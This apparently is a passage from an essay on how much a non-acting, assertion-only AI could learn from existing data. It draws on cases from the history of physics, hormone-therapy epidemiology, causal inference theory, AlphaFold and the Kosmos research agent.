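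He had used Duhem's kind of reasoning both times, keeping the theory and changing an assumption about what else was in the sky. A calibrated AI in 1860 would probably have rated Vulcan's existence as likely too, partly because this approach had worked so well for Neptune. Suppose it put the probability at 80%, and each careful search had a 70% chance of finding the planet if it was there. If three independent searches found nothing, the probability would fall to about 10%. But as with the chemist's trial, somebody had to look before anyone could know the result.

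After the failed searches, Mercury's orbit still had no explanation. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, astronomers in the late nineteenth century tried both searching for unseen matter and changing the law of gravity. The problem had become harder to dismiss because Simon Newcomb's better data and calculations of 1882 put the unexplained advance at about 43 arcseconds a century.

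### An answer from data already in hand

On 18 November 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity adds an advance of 43 arcseconds a century to Newton's result. As Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, explain, this closed a gap that astronomers then put at 45 ± 5. The extra advance in each orbit, as an angle in radians, is

6π × G × M ÷ (c² × a × (1 − e²))

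Here M is the Sun's mass, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury the advance is only about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, but the planet completes about 415 orbits a century, so the advances add up to 43 arcseconds. Astronomers could detect such a small effect because they had been timing Mercury for generations.

The formula contains no number that Einstein could adjust to fit Mercury. Someone could also get the 43 arcseconds by changing Newton's law so that gravity weakens slightly faster than the inverse square of the distance, but specifying how much faster takes extra bits, and nothing else in the theory explains that number. Simplicity was a useful guide here because both theories had to fit a precise measurement.

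Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without new observations of the planet. An assertion-only system with the physics library of 1914 and enough computing power might therefore have found general relativity and shown that it explained the orbit. That library was a far richer starting point than three frames of a falling apple, because it contained the astronomers' records and Einstein's special relativity, which was itself a response to the physics of light.

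People disagree about how much Einstein relied on evidence. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* says that Einstein had almost no experimental data when he invented general relativity. But his *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that it takes about 27 bits of evidence to pick out the right theory from 100 million candidates, so Einstein must already have had plenty when he wrote down the right equations. Commenters on that essay object that Einstein may have been lucky, since many theorists have been just as confident and wrong. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (Smolin, 2015) argues that Einstein followed physical insights, and rejects the popular idea that he simply followed beautiful mathematics. Those insights drew on older observations, so they don't show that pure thought was enough.

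Einstein needed more than one attempt to find the right theory. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated what an earlier draft of the theory implied for Mercury. Janssen and Renn describe how the pair first got about 1,800 arcseconds a century, because they had used a mass for the Sun ten times too large and their formula squared it. With the right mass, the answer was 18, less than half of what they needed. Einstein kept working on the draft anyway, which Janssen and Renn consider rational because the result was disappointing but did not refute the theory. In 1915, he listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for giving the draft up.

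*Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) discusses whether facts that scientists already know can support a new theory. Bayes' rule seems to imply that they cannot, because if everyone is already certain of the evidence, P(E) is 1, and learning it again leaves every probability unchanged. But Einstein did learn something new in November 1915, when he calculated that his theory implied the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have known this as soon as it considered the theory, and would have counted the old measurements in the theory's favour from the start.

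### The eclipse of 1919

General relativity also implied that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight, which nobody had yet measured reliably. Light that just grazes the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) explains that British astronomers set out to test three predictions: the full deflection, the Newtonian half-deflection and no deflection. The Moon blocks the Sun's glare during a total eclipse, so the astronomers could photograph stars close to the Sun and compare their positions with those in photographs taken when the Sun was elsewhere in the sky.

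The 1919 eclipse measurements were observations, not an experiment, because the astronomers could not move the Sun. They could compare the same stars with and without the Sun nearby only because its position in the sky changes during the year. Researchers in medicine rarely get such a clear comparison without intervening. But the astronomers still had to choose what to measure, ship telescopes to Brazil and Príncipe, and wait for the sky to clear. An AI that only asserts truths could have calculated what each theory predicted and recommended the expedition.

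*A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020) gives the results. Clouds spoiled most of the photographs from Príncipe, and the two usable ones gave 1.61 ± 0.30 arcseconds. At Sobral in Brazil, a small backup telescope gave 1.98 ± 0.16. The main telescope there gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers set aside its blurred images. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) puts the chance of agreement with the Newtonian value at 10% for Príncipe and less than 1 in 1,000 for the small Sobral telescope.

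Critics have since accused Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe team and admired Einstein's theory, of choosing the data that suited it. But Frank Dyson, who was sceptical of the theory, decided which data to use, in consultation with Charles Davidson, one of the observers at Sobral. The decision mattered because a simple average of the three results is about 1.5 arcseconds, which matches none of the predictions well. An AI that received only the three numbers could not have known that one came from an out-of-focus telescope.

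Most of the Sobral photographs survived. According to *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), researchers measured them again in 1978, using both coordinates of each star to better separate the bending of light from a change in the picture's scale. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) gives the new result as 1.87 ± 0.13 arcseconds, close to Einstein's prediction. The photographs still contained information that no analysis of the figures published in 1919 alone could have recovered.

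## Hormone therapy and heart disease: what observation alone can get wrong

Medical researchers cannot observe the same woman both taking a drug for ten years and going without it for those years, so they have to compare different women. According to *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, hormone therapy after menopause is one of the best-known cases in which such comparisons disagreed with an experiment. For years, observational studies suggested that the therapy protected women's hearts. Researchers then ran a large trial that assigned women to the therapy at random, and they found no such protection.

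### Opposite answers from two large studies

The Nurses' Health Study began in 1976, when 121,700 American nurses filled in a questionnaire about their health and hormone use. They received a new one every two years. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reported on 70,533 postmenopausal nurses from the study with no history of heart disease or stroke. Over 20 years, these women had 1,258 heart attacks or coronary deaths. Women currently taking hormones had 0.61 times the risk of women who had never taken them. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data if chance is the only source of error, was 0.52 to 0.71.

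The researchers knew that women who choose hormones might be healthier anyway. Hormone users were leaner and smoked less. The ratio was 0.54 before the researchers adjusted for these differences, and rose only to 0.64 when they also adjusted for diet, aspirin and exercise. All the women were nurses with similar access to health care, and the result was almost the same among those who saw a doctor regularly. Grodstein and colleagues concluded that lifestyle probably did not explain the lower risk among hormone users. Other studies gave similar results. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled them and found a ratio of 0.66 (0.53 to 0.84) for oestrogen combined with progestin, a second hormone.

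The Women's Health Initiative tested that combination in an experiment. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that 40 American clinics recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The researchers randomly assigned 8,506 to a daily hormone pill and 8,102 to a placebo. The trial was due to run for 8.5 years, but its monitoring board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancer had passed a preset limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The hazard ratio for coronary disease, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). The hormone group had 7 more coronary events a year for every 10,000 women.

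*Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a final hazard ratio of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54). Adjusting for the monitoring board's repeated looks at the data widened the interval to 0.97 to 1.60. The evidence of overall harm was therefore borderline, but the results were clearly inconsistent with a 40% reduction in risk.

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. For the combined therapy alone, the nurses' ratio was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85). If both studies had measured the same effect without bias, the probability of a gap this wide would have been well under one in a thousand. Recruiting more nurses would only have narrowed the interval around the same misleading figure.

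The nurses' data agreed with the trial on stroke. They showed a higher risk with the combined therapy, at 1.45 (1.10 to 1.92), and the trial found 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85). But before the trial, a reader of the nurses' results had no obvious reason to trust the stroke figure more than the heart attack figure.

### The same nurses, analysed as a trial

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' data to imitate the trial. They treated the records as a sequence of small trials. In each one, they grouped eligible women by whether they had started the combined therapy and compared the two groups from then on, regardless of what the women did later.

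| Analysis | Risk ratio soon after starting | Risk ratio overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, original analysis | 0.40 (0.21 to 0.77), under one year of use | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) |
| Randomized trial | 1.81 (1.09 to 3.01), first year | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |
| Nurses, analysed as a trial | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20), first two years | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) |

The overall protection disappeared, and a possible early harm appeared. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference between the nurses' results and the trial's to length of follow-up and how long after menopause the women started hormone therapy.

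According to a methodological essay called *Point*, the older studies went wrong by comparing women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. If the therapy is most dangerous at first, most current users have already come through the dangerous period.

The questionnaires made this worse. Suppose a nurse reported in June that she took no hormones, started taking them in September, and had a heart attack in February. The original analysis took her hormone use from the June form, so it counted her heart attack among the non-users. If she had stayed well until the next questionnaire, it would then have counted her as a user.

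So the main problem does not seem to have been hidden differences in the women's health. Researchers now often design observational studies around when people start a drug. For example, *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* uses Swedish national registers to compare women who began hormones with women who did not.

### Whether anyone would have known without the trial

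The reanalysis used no data from the trial, so someone could have done it earlier. The Nurses' Health Study team came close. They already had a warning from HERS, a smaller trial in women who had heart disease. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that HERS found no overall effect on coronary events (a ratio of 0.99) but an increase in the first year (a ratio of 1.52). Grodstein, Manson and Stampfer describe that early increase as unexpected in *Postmenopausal Hormone Use and Secondary Prevention of Coronary Events*. The Women's Health Initiative had also announced early signs of the same increase in healthy women.

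The team therefore looked for early harm among the healthy nurses in their 2000 paper, and found the 0.40 in the table, based on nine coronary events. They thought there was a negligible chance that they had missed an increase like the one in HERS. They also noted that they had probably underestimated how long women had been taking hormones, by about a year on average, which limited what they could say about the first months. Although they had identified this weakness, their analysis still pointed in the wrong direction.

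Others responded by asking for more experiments. Sadovsky, in *Tips from Other Journals*, summarises an editorial by Grady and Hulley, who wanted more support from randomized trials before doctors recommended hormones to prevent heart disease.

An assertion-only system with the nurses' records might have done better. It could have run thousands of analyses, including the right one, and noticed how much the answer depended on when each woman counted as a user. A calibrated system should then have become much less confident that hormones protect the heart. But it could not have established the early harm, because an interval from 0.92 to 2.20 is consistent with no harm. The best reason to prefer the new analysis is that its results resemble the trial's, and the system would have lacked that reason. Someone might well have found the right method without the trial, but I doubt many people would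 have believed its results.

### Two models that no amount of watching can separate

A hidden common cause, or confounder, can mislead researchers even when they record every date correctly. Suppose they record whether each woman takes a certain pill (X) and whether her heart is healthy ten years later (Y). Half the women take the pill. Of those who do, 80% have healthy hearts, compared with 20% of those who don't.

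In one model, women decide on a whim whether to take the pill, and taking it raises the chance of a healthy heart from 20% to 80%.

In a rival model, the pill does nothing, and a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y. The coin might stand for being rich or poor. On heads, the woman takes the pill and has an 80% chance of a healthy heart. On tails, she doesn't take the pill and has a 20% chance.

Both models predict exactly the same records:

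| | Healthy heart | Unhealthy heart |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the pill | 40% | 10% |
| Doesn't take it | 10% | 40% |

Each possible record has the same probability under both models, so a million more records would give no evidence about which model is right.

Now suppose the researchers set X by hand, by giving the pill to women regardless of what they would have chosen. If the pill works, 80% of them will have healthy hearts. If the coin is responsible, it still lands heads for half of them and tails for the other half, so the share is

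0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

A small experiment would be enough to distinguish the two models. If 16 of 20 women given the pill had healthy hearts, that result would be about 47 times as probable under the first model as under the coin model. If only 10 did, the result would be about 87 times as probable under the coin model as under the first.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant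 patients have.

Questions about seeing are about what one fact indicates about another, written P(Y given X). For example, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, so the drug looks excellent.

Questions about doing concern what would happen if somebody changed something. The probability of Y if somebody set X is written P(Y given do(X)). If doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug looks good in the records only because doctors choose the right patients for it.

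Questions about imagining concern what would have happened otherwise. For example, of the patients who didn't take the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it. Even a perfect trial may not answer such a question. If equal numbers of patients survive with and without a drug, the drug may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill as many others.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer all the questions at a higher level. "Almost never" means that if someone picked a causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over possible models, the probability of getting one where data from a lower level were enough would be zero.

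The result for seeing and doing is even stronger because it has no exceptions. For any model in which some variables depend on others, there is a rival model in which a single hidden variable sets everything, as the coin does. The rival predicts the same observations but different results when somebody intervenes.

More observations of the same variables cannot rule out the rival, whereas better observations of the sky could decide between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity.

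### Assumptions that can replace an experiment

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under their theorem. The theorem means that drawing causal conclusions from observations requires added assumptions, and some assumptions are quite safe.

The safest assumption is probably that causes come before their effects. A heart attack in March cannot have caused a decision in January to take a pill. This rules out Y causing X, but it doesn't rule out the coin causing both, because the coin lands before either.

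Researchers can also assume that they have recorded every important confounder and compare only women who are alike in those respects. This would fail in the coin example because every woman whose coin lands heads takes the pill, so there is no similar woman without the pill to compare her with. Researchers would need at least a few rich women who didn't take it.

A more general method is to draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct effect. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure for determining whether a diagram and some data are enough to answer a given question. An assertion-only system could use this procedure well and truthfully report that, if a certain diagram is right, a pill raises the chance of a healthy heart by a certain amount. But it would still need grounds for believing the diagram.

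Sometimes the data support part of the diagram. Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer are unrelated over the whole year, but are related on days when the lawn is wet, because if it hasn't rained, the sprinkler must have run. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern suggests that rain and the sprinkler both make the lawn wet, rather than the wet lawn causing either of them. The inference also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables look unrelated because they are, and not because opposite effects cancel out.

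Natural experiments are often more convincing. In these, something other than the researcher changes X, in a way that has little to do with the confounders. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), the physician John Snow compared London houses supplied by two water companies. One drew its water from a part of the Thames full of sewage, while the other had moved its intake upstream. Their pipes ran down the same streets, and most residents had not chosen their supplier. In the first weeks of the 1854 epidemic, the houses with dirty water had eight to nine times as many cholera deaths per house as the others. Snow obtained good evidence about what would happen if somebody changed a house's water supply, without changing any himself.

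An AI that reads everything might be very good at finding natural experiments that people have overlooked. It would have to argue, as Snow did, that the two groups were otherwise alike. There may not be a natural experiment for every question, and there cannot be one for a drug that nobody has taken.

### How many experiments are enough

When observations and assumptions aren't enough to identify causes, somebody has to do experiments, but perhaps not very many. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables.

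Suppose a biologist wants to know which of 64 genes affect which others. If she can randomize the activity of only one gene in each experiment, she may need N − 1 experiments, or 63. If she can randomize as many genes at once as she likes, the number falls to

log₂(N) + 1

which is only 7. For about a thousand genes it would be 11 at most.

If she randomizes one gene and leaves another alone, she can see whether the first affects the second. Every pair of genes needs at least one such experiment, and six experiments are enough to cover them all. She numbers the genes from 0 to 63 in binary, which takes six digits. In the first experiment she randomizes every gene whose first digit is 1, in the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes one of them and not the other. In a seventh round she changes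 nothing and observes which genes vary together. This tells her whether two genes have any direct link when the experiments have tested only one direction.

If she can randomize at most k genes at a time, and k is less than half of N, the number becomes

(N/k − 1) + N/(2k) × log₂(k)

With 64 genes and a limit of 8 at a time, that is 7 + 12 = 19 experiments.

These figures are for the worst case, in which every gene is directly linked to every other. Existing knowledge can reduce them. They are also based on the assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or bias in which samples the biologist sees, and that each experiment is large enough to give a clear answer. Real genes often violate at least one of these assumptions. If there are hidden common causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments on single variables are enough, or 2 × log₂(N) experiments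 on many variables at once. For 64 genes, that would be 64 or 12 experiments.

The binary plan doesn't depend on any results, so an assertion-only system could write all of it before the experiments began, and the biologist would carry out every intervention. In medicine such a plan would rarely be possible, since no one can randomly assign people's incomes, smoking habits and hormones all at once.

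### Whether the AI has to do the experiments itself

Some researchers go further and argue that an AI must interact with the world to gain causal knowledge, a common objection to Scientist AI. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) writes that knowledge of what happens when someone perturbs a system "cannot be passively observed in static data". He argues that an AI has to acquire this knowledge by interacting with the world or with a reliable causal model of it.

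In both cases, the reply is that static data can include other people's experiments, such as the Women's Health Initiative trial. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point about language models, whose training text describes many experiments, often with explanations of the results.

They also tested whether a system could learn to experiment by studying records of someone else's experiments. Their simulated world had five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them changed each round. In the records, an expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained an AI agent only to imitate these records. D never affected E in any of them, even indirectly.

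They then let the agent act in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented on each variable, discovered the new link and used it, scoring close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than simpler rules based on correlations did. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any round, the agent also learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations the records had never covered.

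Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, did something similar in a game where it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The researchers showed it four worked examples in which one of these properties was never the answer. It could then solve games in which that property was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

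These worlds were small, and someone had already chosen the variables and the possible actions, which is often the hard part of real science. Lampinen and colleagues also expect systems that learn by acting to develop more reliable strategies than those that only study records. And although the agents learned how to experiment without running experiments themselves, they had to intervene in a new world to find its links, because watching was not enough.

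An assertion-only system could probably learn to design experiments in the same way, from records alone, and leave the intervening to people.

The Women's Health Initiative trial left a causal question open. The women in it were 63 on average, though many women start hormones much younger, and all those on hormones took the same pill at the same dose. For women within ten years of menopause, Hernán and colleagues estimated a coronary ratio of 0.84, with a range (0.61 to 1.14) consistent with a useful benefit or a slight harm. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* found fewer heart attacks among hormone users in observational studies published since 2000 (0.79), and noted that the women in trials were older and less healthy. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports on a long-term study that found no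 added risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death at ages 45 to 59. The American drug regulator had removed its strongest warning from hormone products a year earlier.

An AI could calculate how large a trial it would take to find out whether starting hormones early really protects the heart. By a standard formula, the trial would need about 1,000 coronary events to have a good chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.84. Among nurses aged 55 to 59 who had never taken hormones, about 174 in 100,000 had such an event each year. At that rate, researchers would have to follow more than 60,000 women for ten years, nearly four times as many as the Women's Health Initiative enrolled in its trial of the combined pill.

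## AlphaFold and Kosmos: findings drawn from existing data

Few medical questions will ever get a trial that large, so it matters how much more people could learn from measurements they already have. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. He got the idea by reading medical papers, without treating any patients or running any experiments. An AI can now read far more papers than he could.

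### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Raynaud's researchers had reported that patients tended to have thick blood, with platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clumped too easily. Other researchers had reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets less sticky. The two groups paid little attention to each other's work, so nobody had concluded that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. Someone could similarly have connected the paper about the chemist's enzyme with the one about the arteries of rats.

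Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients, who were randomly assigned to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that after six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold stopped the blood flow in a finger had risen from 31 minutes to 47. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. They found no such benefit in patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

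In a 1989 letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson cited the trial to support his view that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge. But the trial was small. If fish oil did nothing, a split at least as favourable as five against one would still occur about one time in eight, though the doctors' own statistical test put the figure at one in 20. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled the randomized trials of such treatments for Raynaud's, including three of fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement, though most of the trials were of poor quality. Swanson had produced a good hypothesis by reading, but testing it required patients, and two decades of tests had not settled whether it was right.

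It is also hard to pick out a good hypothesis from the many that could be produced in this way. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program ranked the list by the number of shared connections, and 1,512th under a more sophisticated measure. If every candidate had needed a trial like the one in Albany, researchers working down either ranking would never have reached fish oil.

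### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, answers the narrower question of what shape a protein folds into, and does so much more reliably. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape helps explain what it does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions whose amino acid sequences they knew.

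AlphaFold learned from those laboratory results, which are stored in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, to predict protein shapes. It also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may be harmful unless the other changes too. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close in the folded protein.

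Jumper and colleagues also used a trained version of the system to predict protein shapes for about 350,000 more sequences. They kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and trained a new version from scratch on both these and the laboratory structures. The new version was considerably more accurate, without any new laboratory measurements. The predictions helped it learn from recorded sequences of proteins whose shapes no one had determined.

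The main check on AlphaFold was CASP, a blind test held every two years. The organisers use structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). The next best method's median error was 2.8 Å.

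AlphaFold is close to a system that only makes assertions. It takes a protein sequence and returns a shape, with a confidence score for each amino acid, and does nothing else. The scores are fairly well calibrated, since on average they rise almost one for one with measured accuracy.

AlphaFold needed no new measurements to make its predictions, but its developers needed some to find out that the predictions were good. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* explains that a laboratory has to produce enough of a protein, purify it and prepare a suitable sample, and that any of these steps can fail. The proteins in the blind test, like those in the training data, had all made it through these steps. Because of this selection bias, AlphaFold's score in the test is weaker evidence of its accuracy on proteins whose structures nobody has managed to determine.

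### Where predictions still need measurement

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory data on crystals of the same proteins (*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, 2023). Many predictions matched the data remarkably well, but some were wrong even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high.

| AlphaFold's confidence score | Median error | Share of amino acids off by more than 2 Å |
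|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

When two laboratories crystallise the same protein in different ways, their structures differ by a median of 0.3 Å, half the error in AlphaFold's most confident predictions. AlphaFold gives a confidence score above 90 to only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins, although many of the rest probably belong to stretches that have no fixed shape.

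Small errors can matter a great deal in drug design, because a drug has to fit against particular atoms. Terwilliger and colleagues examined AlphaFold's predictions of side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone. At least 7% of the side chains predicted with moderate or high confidence clearly contradicted the data. The rate was the same for amino acids that researchers had singled out in their papers, so AlphaFold was no more reliable about the parts biologists cared about most.

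These figures are for the 2021 version, which ignored drugs and other molecules attached to the protein. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, includes many of them, so the gap has narrowed. But a protein's shape can also depend on the temperature and the surrounding solution, and a model cannot account for conditions missing from its input. As of 2026, that is still a good reason to measure a protein's shape when its shape under particular conditions matters.

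Predictions also make the measurements easier. X-ray crystallography records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not the timing of the scattered waves. Biologists often recover the timing by starting from a similar structure. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions have worked as starting points where every structure in the archive had failed, and for a protein that folds in a way nobody had seen before. The measurement then shows where the prediction was wrong.

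### When a prediction counts as evidence

Terwilliger and colleagues call AlphaFold's predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". A hypothesis still needs evidence, so it matters whether a prediction can itself serve as evidence for further conclusions. Khosrowi and Finn's *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* discusses this question using an imaginary system called AlphaPot. Its developers train it on 3D scans of ancient pottery until it can accurately restore pots that they have broken on purpose. An archaeologist then gives it a pot whose missing pieces would show where it was made. AlphaPot fills them in, and the result suggests that two communities traded. The archaeologist has to decide whether the restored pot is evidence of trade or only a guess about what the pot looked like.

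Khosrowi and Finn argue that AlphaPot's answer is at least "higher-order evidence", though a sceptic would call it a guess because AlphaPot has only worked out what follows from the scans. The term comes from the philosopher Wendy Parker and means evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who could never study thousands of scans learns from the answer that the scans favour a certain shape.

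They also sketch a more ambitious argument, based on a philosophical view that a pattern exists only once someone or something has picked it out of the data. On this view, if AlphaPot finds a pattern that no expert could, it may have created new evidence, which they call synthetic evidence. For now, they apply this argument only to archaeology and other historical sciences.

The modest claim seems to be enough. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could get anything AlphaPot would teach it from the scans, but archaeologists don't have that power. Suppose an archaeologist thinks two shapes are equally likely, and AlphaPot has chosen correctly in 90% of similar cases. By Bayes' rule, its answer should raise her probability for the shape it chose from 50% to 90%. She doesn't need to know whether the pattern existed before AlphaPot found it.

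She should not count the same evidence twice. Running AlphaPot again would add little, and so would citing the scans as separate support for its answer. She should also trust the 90% only if her pot resembles the ones in the tests. A biologist who is unsure about an AlphaFold prediction can often measure the protein, but the missing pieces of an ancient pot may no longer exist.

A biologist who learns from AlphaFold the approximate shape of a protein that nobody has ever measured has learned something new. Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, argues that AlphaFold provides no new knowledge on its own and only makes analysing existing information more efficient. She is right that it would have failed without the structures people had measured. But by her standard, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 would not be new knowledge either,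 because it was already implicit in the axioms of mathematics.

### How Kosmos works

AlphaFold answers one kind of question, whereas Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, can analyse data from many fields. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how a scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out why certain brain cells are vulnerable to ageing. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours, choosing its own steps towards the objective. This makes it an agent, but it runs no laboratory experiments.

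Kosmos works in cycles, each with up to ten tasks for copies of two AI agents. One agent writes and runs code to analyse data, and the other searches for papers and reads them. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. When it judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

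On average, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run. Scientists who worked with it estimated that a 20-cycle run did about six months of their own work. Mitchener and colleagues made a cruder estimate of about four months, assuming a person would need 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The share was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations of the results, where a scientist would usually look for the discovery. The account of a single discovery contains about 25 claims, so at the overall rate around five of them would be wrong. A strict rule of truthfulness would therefore exclude most of these reports.

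### Two of its seven discoveries

Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings already described in manuscripts that Kosmos did not read during its runs. The other four added something new, although in two cases this was mainly extra support for earlier findings. No new laboratory experiment had confirmed any of the four when the paper came out in November 2025.

One of the four is about scarring of the heart muscle, which contributes to heart failure. Kosmos used a kind of natural experiment called Mendelian randomization. People inherit their gene variants more or less at random, and some variants raise the level of a particular protein in the blood. If people with those variants also have less scarring, the protein may reduce it, because their habits cannot have affected which variants they inherited. The method can still mislead if a variant affects the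 heart other than through the protein.

Kosmos found the strongest evidence for a protein called SOD2, for which earlier researchers had reported only a correlation with scarring. A human team ran the same kind of analysis on the same data and also ranked SOD2 first. Each analysis picked out 32 proteins, 31 of them the same. But people had told Kosmos which method and software to use, and it made mistakes. It misread some of the data in one check, which failed, and suggested a molecular mechanism at a site that doesn't match current databases. Laboratory tests of its ideas about SOD2 were still under way.

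Another discovery was more clearly Kosmos's own. Alzheimer's disease damages neurons in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex earlier than most other neurons. Kosmos received data on gene activity in the brains of mice of different ages. It found that the gene *Atp10a*, which was unusually active in these neurons, became less active with age. It identified the gene's product from the literature as a flippase, an enzyme that keeps certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Kosmos then checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that nine of them had declined too.

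One of those fats, when it appears on the outside of a cell, acts as an "eat-me" signal that prompts the brain's immune cells to swallow the cell. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases, show this signal and get swallowed. Consistent with this, genes for detecting the signal and swallowing cells had become more active in the immune cells.

The researchers who had collected the mouse data hadn't thought of this. Mitchener and colleagues found the same changes, though smaller, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in people with Alzheimer's. These checks make a fluke less likely, but they don't show that losing flippases causes the damage, since ageing might cause both separately. To find out, someone could restore the flippases in old mice and see whether more of their neurons survive.

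People's choice of what to measure also limited Kosmos in a study of chilled mouse brains, one of the three in which it reproduced an earlier finding. The cold brains contained more of certain building blocks of DNA and RNA, and Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making more from scratch. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the cells were making it, so no further analysis of those amounts could have shown whether this was right.

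### Whether past records can lead to new theories

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that a system trained on the past cannot originate a theory, however much data it has. They say AI systems learn probabilities from existing data and so tend to repeat what people already think, whereas people can hold a belief that the data seem to contradict and then look for new data to support it. Their main example is the Wright brothers. Around 1900 many experts doubted that powered flight was practical, and many failed attempts supported them. The Wrights believed it was possible, divided the task into problems such as lift and steering, and did experiments to solve each one. Felin and Holweg also argue that a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633 would have sided against Galileo.

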